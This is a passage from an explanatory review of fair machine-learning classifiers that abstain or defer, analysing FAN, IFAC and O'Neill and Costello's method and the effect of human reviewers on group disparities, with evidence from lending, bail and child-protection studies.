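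For the lender in the running example, the gap in base rates is 0.18 and both error rates are 0.2. With zero disparity, the formula gives 1 − 1.02/0.8 = −0.275, so the program needs no abstention. Because it has the true outcomes, it can approve only people who will repay, refusing 180 of the 500 good borrowers in A so that each group gets 320 loans. The error rate is 18% in A, zero in B and 9% overall, down from 20%.

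A real lender has only the scores, so demographic parity without abstention raises its error rate to 29%. The lender cannot reverse any decisions under the "no harm" requirement, because each reversal has an 80% chance of being wrong and would push the group's expected error rate above 20%. Under FAN's measure of disparity, it would have to leave 300 high scorers in A undecided, or 30% of the group, although the theorem requires no abstentions.

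The program's solution also shows a weakness in the "no harm" requirement, which limits only the total number of errors. The number of good borrowers refused in A rises from 100 to 180, raising the FNR from 20% to 36%, even though the error rate falls.

Yin and colleagues prove that the program always has a solution under equal opportunity and equalized odds, even with no abstention. The proof for equalized odds sets every decision to the true outcome. They acknowledge that such a solution is trivial and suggest also requiring the program's decisions before abstention to contain at least as many errors as the best classifier's.

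The results on the Adult training data look much like the trivial solution. At every setting shown, the program raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points in one group and 9.8 in the other. The original classifier had misclassified about 1.2% and 9.7% of these groups, so the program corrected nearly every mistake.

This makes the networks' task very hard. To imitate the reversals, a network has to find the original classifier's mistakes using the same features plus the classifier's score. If the features revealed most of those mistakes, a well-trained classifier would not have made them. The abstaining network matched the program on 80% to 96% of training cases, and the reversing network on 76% to 98%. Some of these rates are weak evidence of learning. On COMPAS, for example, with a 10% abstention limit, the abstaining network matched about 90% of the program's choices under demographic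 parity, but a network that never abstained would have done as well if the program used its full allowance.

### Results on test data

Yin and colleagues tested FAN on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, where the task is to predict who will drop out within two years. They let it abstain on up to 30% of each group. An earlier draft of *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* includes another COMPAS experiment, under equal opportunity. The table gives approximate ranges, in percentage points, across the settings they plotted.

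| Test data and standard | Original gap | Reduction in gap | Change in a group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, equal opportunity | 20 | 4 to 18 | 0 to +2 |
| Law school, equal opportunity | 9 | −2 to +5 | 0 to +4 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 19 | 0 to 13 | −7 to +1 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 22 | 0 to 15 | −5 to 0 |

FAN did well on Adult, but the data are unusual, which makes the figures hard to compare with other work on that dataset. The training, validation and test sets total 55,768 records, several thousand more than the original dataset contains. The original classifier's rates of positive decisions also differed by about 60 percentage points between men and women, compared with 19 for Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network.

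FAN is meant to avoid reducing any group's accuracy, but on COMPAS under equal opportunity, accuracy fell in both groups at every setting shown. Yin and colleagues describe FAN's losses of accuracy as slight and attribute them to imperfect imitation caused by the type of network. A more likely cause is that reoffending is hard to predict from these features, since the original classifier was only 72% accurate even on its training data.

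FAN generally reduced disparity more, and lost less accuracy, than Madras and colleagues' learning to reject and Lee and colleagues' sufficiency method. But the comparison did not measure PPV, which the sufficiency method aims to equalize.

### Requiring equal abstention rates

The program may abstain on many people in one group and none in the other. Yin and colleagues consider a further constraint that limits the difference in abstention rates between groups among people with the same true outcome. Adding a constraint can never reduce the minimum number of errors, and it can greatly increase the abstention required.

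In the example with base rates of 60% and 30%, the program needed to abstain on 5.6% of the first group and nobody in the second. If it must abstain on the same share of truly positive people in both groups, it has to leave 24% of them undecided in each, which is 14.3% of the first group and 7.1% of the second. It needs more abstentions because each one in the second group removes an approval there and widens the gap again.

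Yin and colleagues also state that the constraint can never reduce either group's error rate or the disparity. This doesn't follow, because the program minimizes only the total number of errors. The lender can either refuse 180 good borrowers in A or approve 180 defaulters in B. These solutions are equally good, but they put the errors in different groups.

### Abstaining on predictions that look unfair

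On five of the six fairness measures in Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark, the best methods decided every case rather than abstaining on uncertain ones. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders and colleagues instead use some abstentions for predictions that look unfair. Their Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC) makes two checks.

The first check looks for rules that describe how the classifier treats a group. In the income data, for example, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of women aged 60 to 69 who work in sales, but for only 40% of men of that age in sales. IFAC keeps a rule if it covers at least 1% of people, the difference is statistically significant, and the classifier usually makes the opposite prediction for otherwise similar people outside the group.

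If a rule covers someone, IFAC makes a second check using situation testing, which Kamiran and colleagues had used to change decisions. It finds the 10 most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the 10 most similar people outside it. If the shares with a good outcome in the two sets differ by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. Its next step also depends on the classifier's confidence.

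| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fairness checks | Keep | Abstain |
| Fails the fairness checks | Abstain | Reverse |

The user sets the total coverage and the share of abstentions that can go to unfair predictions. Lenders and colleagues justify reversing predictions that are both unfair and uncertain by arguing that they are probably wrong. But if the probabilities are correct, a prediction with a 55% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than its opposite. In their experiments, more reversals brought the groups' rates of positive decisions closer together but lowered accuracy.

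IFAC also gives the reviewer an explanation when it abstains. In one example, it abstains on low-income predictions for two black women in their thirties who work in management, because most similar white men have high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman have more education and work longer hours than she does, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The men compared with the second woman match her in education and hours, so a reviewer might reverse hers. No reviewers took part in the experiments, so it is unclear how much the explanations would help.

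Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on census incomes, with six groups defined by race and sex, and on Wisconsin criminal records, with three racial groups. In the Wisconsin data, the positive class is people who do not reoffend. The methods that abstain had 80% coverage. The FNR gap is the highest group FNR minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Data and model | Accuracy: all decided | Accuracy: uncertainty only | Accuracy: IFAC | FNR gap: all decided | FNR gap: uncertainty only | FNR gap: IFAC |
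|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 78% | 83% | 80% | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| Income, neural network | 80% | 86% | 83% | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| Income, XGBoost | 81% | 87% | 84% | 33 | 65 | 29 |
| Wisconsin, random forest | 62% | 65% | 65% | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Wisconsin, neural network | 63% | 66% | 66% | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Wisconsin, XGBoost | 63% | 66% | 66% | 14 | 14 | 14 |

On the income data, IFAC kept about half of the accuracy gained by abstaining and narrowed the gap compared with no abstention. Part of the narrowing came from worse results for white men. With the random forest, their FNR rose from 33% to 37%, while it fell from 60% to 49% for black women and from 57% to 44% for white women. The figures for the smallest groups have standard errors of up to 29 points.

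The effect was weaker in Wisconsin, and there was none with XGBoost. Lenders and colleagues blame the 30-point threshold in the second check. When they lowered it to zero, so that almost any prediction covered by a rule counted as unfair, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups.

They did not compare IFAC with Schreuder and Chzhen's classifier because, they said, that classifier handles only one sensitive attribute with two values. But its formulas have a separate multiplier for each group, so it could treat the six combinations of race and sex as six groups. The comparison would be useful because IFAC does not guarantee any particular limit on the gap.

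Another problem is that IFAC can classify an accurate prediction as unfair. If employers pay black women less than similar white men, a prediction that a black woman has a low income may be accurate, and the unfairness is in her pay. Whether to withhold the prediction depends on its use. Withholding it could matter a great deal if a bank used predicted income as a sign of ability, but very little if a charity used it to find people who need help.

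### Abstaining when neither answer fits the evidence

O'Neill and Costello, in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, start from the principle that people with identical recorded features must get the same prediction. Suppose 100 people share the same recorded features and 50 of them are positive. Whichever prediction the classifier gives them all, it will be wrong about half of them. The sample is large enough to show that the true rate is near 50%, so O'Neill and Costello argue that the classifier should abstain.

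Their test starts by treating every possible rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *T* of *N* identical people turn out positive, the rate follows a Beta(*T* + 1, *N* − *T* + 1) distribution. This distribution gives the probability that a new sample of *N* such people would be all negative, and the probability that it would be all positive. If either probability is extremely small, the test rules out the corresponding prediction. The cut-offs in their experiments were around one in a million or lower.

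With 50 positives among 100 people, the probability of an all-negative sample is about 1 in 10¹⁹, as is that of an all-positive one, so the test rules out both predictions and the classifier abstains. With 3 positives among 6 people, each probability is about 5%, so the test rules out neither prediction. The classifier then uses larger, overlapping groups to choose between them. An optimizer looks for predictions that make the number of positive predictions plausible in all the larger groups at once, given each group's outcomes.

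One such group in Adult consists of 103 married, non-white women who have more education and work in office jobs. Of these women, 34 have high incomes, and the plausible range is 2 to 67 high-income predictions. A decision tree and a neural network predicted a high income for none of them, while O'Neill and Costello's classifier predicted one for 10.

This approach avoids abstaining on people just because their group is small. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer identical people, so a method that abstained whenever it had little data would abstain on non-white people more often.

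The test, however, checks whether everyone in a group could plausibly have the same outcome, not how close the group is to 50%. If 900 of 1,000 identical people are positive, an all-positive sample is practically impossible, so the classifier abstains even though a positive prediction would be right 90% of the time. If the lender's applicants with the same group and score counted as identical, the classifier would abstain on all 2,000, although its decisions would be right 80% of the time. But it would make a prediction for the six people whose outcomes are evenly split.

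O'Neill and Costello acknowledge that the test can rule out an accurate prediction, and regard abstaining as the only consistent response. But collecting more data can then make the classifier abstain more, because in a large enough set of identical people, even a small share of exceptions rules out both answers. This may explain much of the result on Adult, where the classifier abstained on 50.4% of people, all from just 63 such sets with an average of 362 people in each. O'Neill and Costello instead take the high rate as a sign that the available features may be insufficient.

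### Is the accuracy comparison fair?

O'Neill and Costello compared their new classifier with a decision tree, a neural network and a method designed to improve calibration in many subgroups. The third dataset, Bank Marketing, records whether customers signed up for a term deposit. All the accuracy figures cover only the people for whom the new classifier made a prediction.

| | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
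|---|---|---|---|
| People per combination of features | 33 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Abstention rate | 50.4% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy: new classifier | 94.2% | 93.6% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy: decision tree | 93.5% | 91.0% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy: neural network | 93.4% | 91.5% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy: calibration method | 92.6% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The new classifier selected which cases to leave out, but the comparison, like those in Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments, did not include ordinary models that abstain at the same rate.

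A more serious problem is that the new classifier used the outcomes of everyone it was tested on. The other models trained on 80% of the data, and cross-validation helped prevent overfitting. Suppose the outcomes of three identical people are decided by coin tosses. A rule that predicts whichever outcome is more common among the three will be correct for 75% of them on average, but for only 50% of new people.

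The results fit this explanation. The new classifier beats the best alternative by 0.7 points on Adult, 2.1 on Bank Marketing and 8.9 on COMPAS, so its lead grows as the number of people per combination shrinks. O'Neill and Costello attribute the large lead on COMPAS to their more careful treatment of small samples. They also argue that the classifier cannot overfit in the usual sense, because it makes only predictions that the evidence supports. But in small groups the test often permits both answers, and the optimizer then favours the outcome that is more common among the same people used to measure accuracy.

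O'Neill and Costello did not use a separate test set because splitting the data would break up the sets of identical people, and they leave such a test to future work. Evaluating on the same data is a reasonable way to check whether predictions agree with that data, but it cannot show how accurate they would be for new people. A fair comparison of the models would also need people whose outcomes none of them had used.

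## What happens to the cases the classifier leaves undecided

Most methods for fair abstention equalize rates across groups only among the cases the classifier decides. A reviewer decides the rest, and applicants care about the final decision, whoever makes it. When the reviewer's decisions are included, gaps between groups usually return, and their size depends on the reviewer.

### Final decisions in the lender's example

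When the lender in the running example abstains on 30% of each group, every measure is equal between the groups among decided cases, but their undecided applicants differ. Group A's are 300 high scorers, of whom 240 will repay, while group B's are 300 low scorers, of whom 60 will repay. The table shows the final rates with three kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Group | Positive decisions | FPR | FNR | PPV | NPV | Error rate |
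|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (decided cases only) | A and B | 28.6% | 9.1% | 38.5% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Knows only the score | A | 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| | B | 20% | 5.9% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Tosses a coin | A | 35% | 14% | 44% | 80% | 66% | 29% |
| | B | 35% | 23.5% | 41% | 54% | 80% | 29% |
| Never errs | A | 44% | 8% | 20% | 91% | 82% | 14% |
| | B | 26% | 5.9% | 31% | 85% | 86% | 14% |

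A reviewer who knows only the score and wants to make as few mistakes as possible approves the 300 high scorers in A and refuses the 300 low scorers in B. The classifier would have made the same decisions, so every rate returns to its original value, even though the lender has paid for 600 reviews.

A reviewer who tosses a coin approves about 150 people in each group, which preserves demographic parity. But half of these 600 decisions contradict the score, and the error rate rises to 29%. The lender had the same error rate when it used group thresholds to achieve demographic parity and decided every case.

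A reviewer who never errs lowers the error rate to 14% and shrinks the gap in FNR from 30 points to 11. The remaining gap comes from the classifier's mistakes, which nobody reviews. The classifier wrongly refuses 100 people in each group, which is 20% of the 500 good borrowers in A and 31% of the 320 in B. It also wrongly approves 40 people in each group, out of 500 who will default in A and 680 in B. PPV, which was equal before the lender began abstaining, now differs by 6 points.

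The impossibility theorems apply to any procedure that eventually sorts everyone into two classes, whether a classifier, a person or both make the decisions. The conflict did not arise among the decided cases because their base rates were equal, but the people left out had base rates of 80% in A and 20% in B. Including them restores the original unequal base rates, so the conflict returns.

Canetti and colleagues suggest that if the reviewer never errs, people might still consider the whole process "procedurally fair", even though its rates differ. That defence has a weakness in this example, because the two groups have unequal access to the reviewer. In B, 37.5% of low scorers get a second look, while in A none do.

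A lender who trusts its reviewer can instead use learning to defer, which chooses the cases to send by considering the final decisions, including the reviewer's. Suppose the lender sends 480 low scorers from B to a reviewer who never errs and decides the rest itself. The reviewer approves the 96 who will repay, and the final FNR is 20% in both groups. This takes 120 fewer reviews than before, though the FPR is still 20% in A and 5.9% in B.

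### How to count an abstention

Abstention requires an adjustment to error rates but not to PPV and NPV, which describe only the positive and negative decisions. In an example from Canetti and colleagues, a classifier gives a positive decision to half of a group's true negatives. If it gives the other half a negative decision, its FPR is 50%. If it abstains on the other half, the FPR is commonly calculated in one of two ways. Leaving abstentions out gives 100%, because every decision about a true negative was wrong, while treating them as correct gives 50%.

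Leaving abstentions out of the error rates requires no assumption about the reviewer. Canetti and colleagues point out that this is still a value judgement, because it gives no weight to whether a review helps or harms the person. Counting abstentions as correct assumes that the reviewer will be right and that waiting does no harm. For the lender, it gives the same FPR and FNR as a reviewer who never errs. The assumption is more reasonable for a doctor who can order a more accurate test than for a judge deciding on bail, who is prone to errors and biases.

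An abstention can also count as a partial harm. If waiting for a reviewer is a fraction *w* as bad for a good borrower as a refusal, the average harm to good borrowers is (100 + 240*w*)/500 in A and (100 + 60*w*)/320 in B. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.38. Good borrowers in B are worse off below that value, and those in A are worse off above it. The choice between the usual ways of counting abstentions therefore determines in advance which group appears disadvantaged.

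### Who waits

The burden of waiting can be unequal even when abstention rates are equal. The lender abstains on 30% of each group, but 48% of the good borrowers in A have to wait, compared with 19% of those in B. A review can only delay or deny loans to the high scorers in A, who would otherwise have got them at once, but it gives a second chance to the low scorers in B, who would otherwise have been turned down.

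The harm from leaving a case undecided depends on the setting. Canetti and colleagues mention defendants who stay in jail until another hearing, patients who need an invasive and expensive test, and people stigmatised by a continuing investigation. A delay in granting a loan may hurt poorer applicants most, including those who are very likely to repay. But automating the easy cases can save money that an organisation may then spend on more careful reviews.

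Sargeant and colleagues examine the burden of abstention under British equality law, using two hypothetical cases, a lender and a criminal court. In both, a person makes every decision with advice from a model, which abstains by withholding that advice when its prediction is uncertain. Groups with sparse or biased records may get uncertain predictions more often. In the lending case, their applications would then take longer and depend more on which loan officer handled them.

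Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is a "particular disadvantage" under the Equality Act 2010. Abstaining could then be unlawful indirect discrimination, unless the lender shows that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals. They think showing the uncertain prediction with a warning is legally safer, although they accept that a warning might prompt biased decisions too. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure waiting times or outcomes at any real lender.

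They also list group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives, which is doubtful. A threshold based on race could amount to direct discrimination, for which, as they explain, British law allows almost no justification.

A dishonest provider could also use abstention to disguise discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues proposed audits to detect this in 2025.

### How a lopsided caseload affects reviewers

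Calculations about abstention usually assume that a reviewer is equally accurate whichever cases arrive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two steps, first examining which cases three deferral methods pass to the reviewer. One defers when the model's confidence is low, one compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's, and one trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

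All three methods deferred a disproportionate share of cases from the class that was rare in training. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. In three other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data and retrained the models. The table shows that class's share of the deferred cases before and after the removal, across the three methods.

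| Dataset | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy photographs | 46% to 53% | 67% to 91% |
| Offensive tweets | 47% to 50% | 90% to 93% |
| Everyday objects and animals (10 classes) | 6% to 7% | 27% to 33% |

When a class is rare both in training and in use, over-selecting it can give the reviewer a more even mix of cases than the hospital sees. If 3.2% of the X-rays in use also show a pneumothorax, these make up about 12% to 15% of the deferred images. The caseload becomes lopsided when a class is rare in training but common in use, as in the galaxy and tweet experiments.

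In the second step, people classified galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each person classified 150 images that one of the methods had deferred, without being told which of their answers were right. Half of the images were smooth for 73 people, 90% for 72 people, and 10% for 81 people. Two of the figures below, marked "about", are calculated from the other averages.

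| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| Mostly non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Participants did worse on whichever class made up most of their images. This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening and mammography, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest a "test-taker's effect", in which students who have answered "B" several times in a row start to doubt themselves because they expect a mix of answers.

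The accuracy figures support the idea that people expected a mixture. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies called about 43% of the images non-smooth, when only 10% were. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies called about 40% of them smooth.

The evidence about streaks is weaker. In the two lopsided conditions, participants were wrong more often when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. This could happen even if nobody reacted to streaks, because a long run usually consists of the more common answer, so a switch is usually to the rare class and likely to be a mistake.

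The study varied the mix of classes and did not involve protected groups, so it does not show that deferral harms one group more than another. Its participants were also amateurs who got no feedback. A loan officer who learns how past loans turned out might adjust to a caseload dominated by one class, or might start to judge applicants by what is usual for their group.

### When reviewers get help with some cases only

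Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared groups in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set is larger when the model is less certain, and the method guarantees that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In a binary task, a set with one answer amounts to a decision, while a set with both is an abstention because it gives the reviewer no information about which answer is right.

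The experiments had 600 participants, who each answered 50 questions in one of three tasks. Some participants had no help. Others saw prediction sets that contained the correct answer about 90% of the time overall, or sets adjusted to contain it about 90% of the time in every group. Researchers often treat the guarantee for every group as the standard of fairness. Cresswell and colleagues measured how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer in each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

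| Task | Groups | Guarantee overall | Guarantee in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an occupation from a photo | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Recognize an occupation from a biography | Sex | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recognize an emotion from a voice | Sex | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Giving every group the same guarantee made the help less equal in all three tasks. Keeping the guarantee for a group that is harder to classify requires larger sets, which are less useful. With the adjusted sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photos of younger people and fell by 9% for photos of older people, though the drop was not statistically significant.

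In a binary task, the same guarantee would mean abstaining more often on the difficult group, so reviewers would get the least help where the model is least accurate. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving each group sets of the same average size, which in a binary task means equal abstention rates, provided that no set is empty. But their tasks had between 8 and 20 possible answers. A set of three answers out of twenty still narrows the choice, while a set containing both binary answers does not, so the effect in a binary task could be larger or smaller.

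### Do reviewers narrow or widen gaps in practice?

There is little field evidence on abstention. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the standard fairness benchmarks for medical images also leave out deferral and cooperation with doctors. The closest evidence comes from institutions where people see an algorithm's advice and make the final decision, and the results there are mixed.

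*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two contrasting cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for black and white children, and the workers' judgement reduced it to 9 points. In Kentucky, a reform recommended lenient bail for defendants with low enough risk scores, but judges overrode the recommendation more often for black defendants. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the racial gap in lenient bail among defendants with identical scores.

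Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They made better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to striking but uninformative events, than the other judges did. Sending undecided cases to these judges could improve both accuracy and fairness, but a court would first have to identify them. Sargeant and colleagues wrongly cite this study of bail judges as evidence about lenders.

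*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's advice followed it 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it. This held across race and gender. In Virginia, by contrast, judges who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give black offenders longer sentences.

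The most encouraging result comes from a larger trial in child protection, covering 4,681 children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the families for whom social workers in an American county could use a risk score when assessing reports. Without the score, workers investigated black children with below-average risk at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children at similar risk. With the score, the rates were similar. Hospital admissions for injuries also fell by 21% among all the children whose reports came with a score, although this estimate is only marginally significant.

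The workers also corrected the algorithm. In simulations, following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers chose. The result for black children is uncertain because there were only 170 of them, and some of the subgroups compared had as few as 23. The trial also differs from abstention because it gave workers an extra source of information instead of removing one.

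The best evidence on lending comes from American mortgages, where race-blind software recommends a decision and the lender makes the final one. In 2018 and 2019, lenders turned down about 18% of black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that among applicants with the same recommendation and similar finances, the gap with white applicants was 2 percentage points for black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Differences in risk that the data didn't capture explained part of the remaining gap. A similar study from the 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

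Lenders can still widen the overall gap between groups without treating similar applicants differently. Many apply stricter standards than the software does, and these standards exclude more minority applicants, whose credit scores are lower on average. A reviewer who consistently applies a strict standard to the applicants a classifier leaves undecided could widen the gap in the same way.

Reviewers may also pay little attention to the score. In an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, Lee and colleagues trained two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores at random. Applicants were not noticeably more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed strongly. These officers also had essays, recommendations and school records.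 A loan officer with little information beyond the score would have less reason to ignore it.
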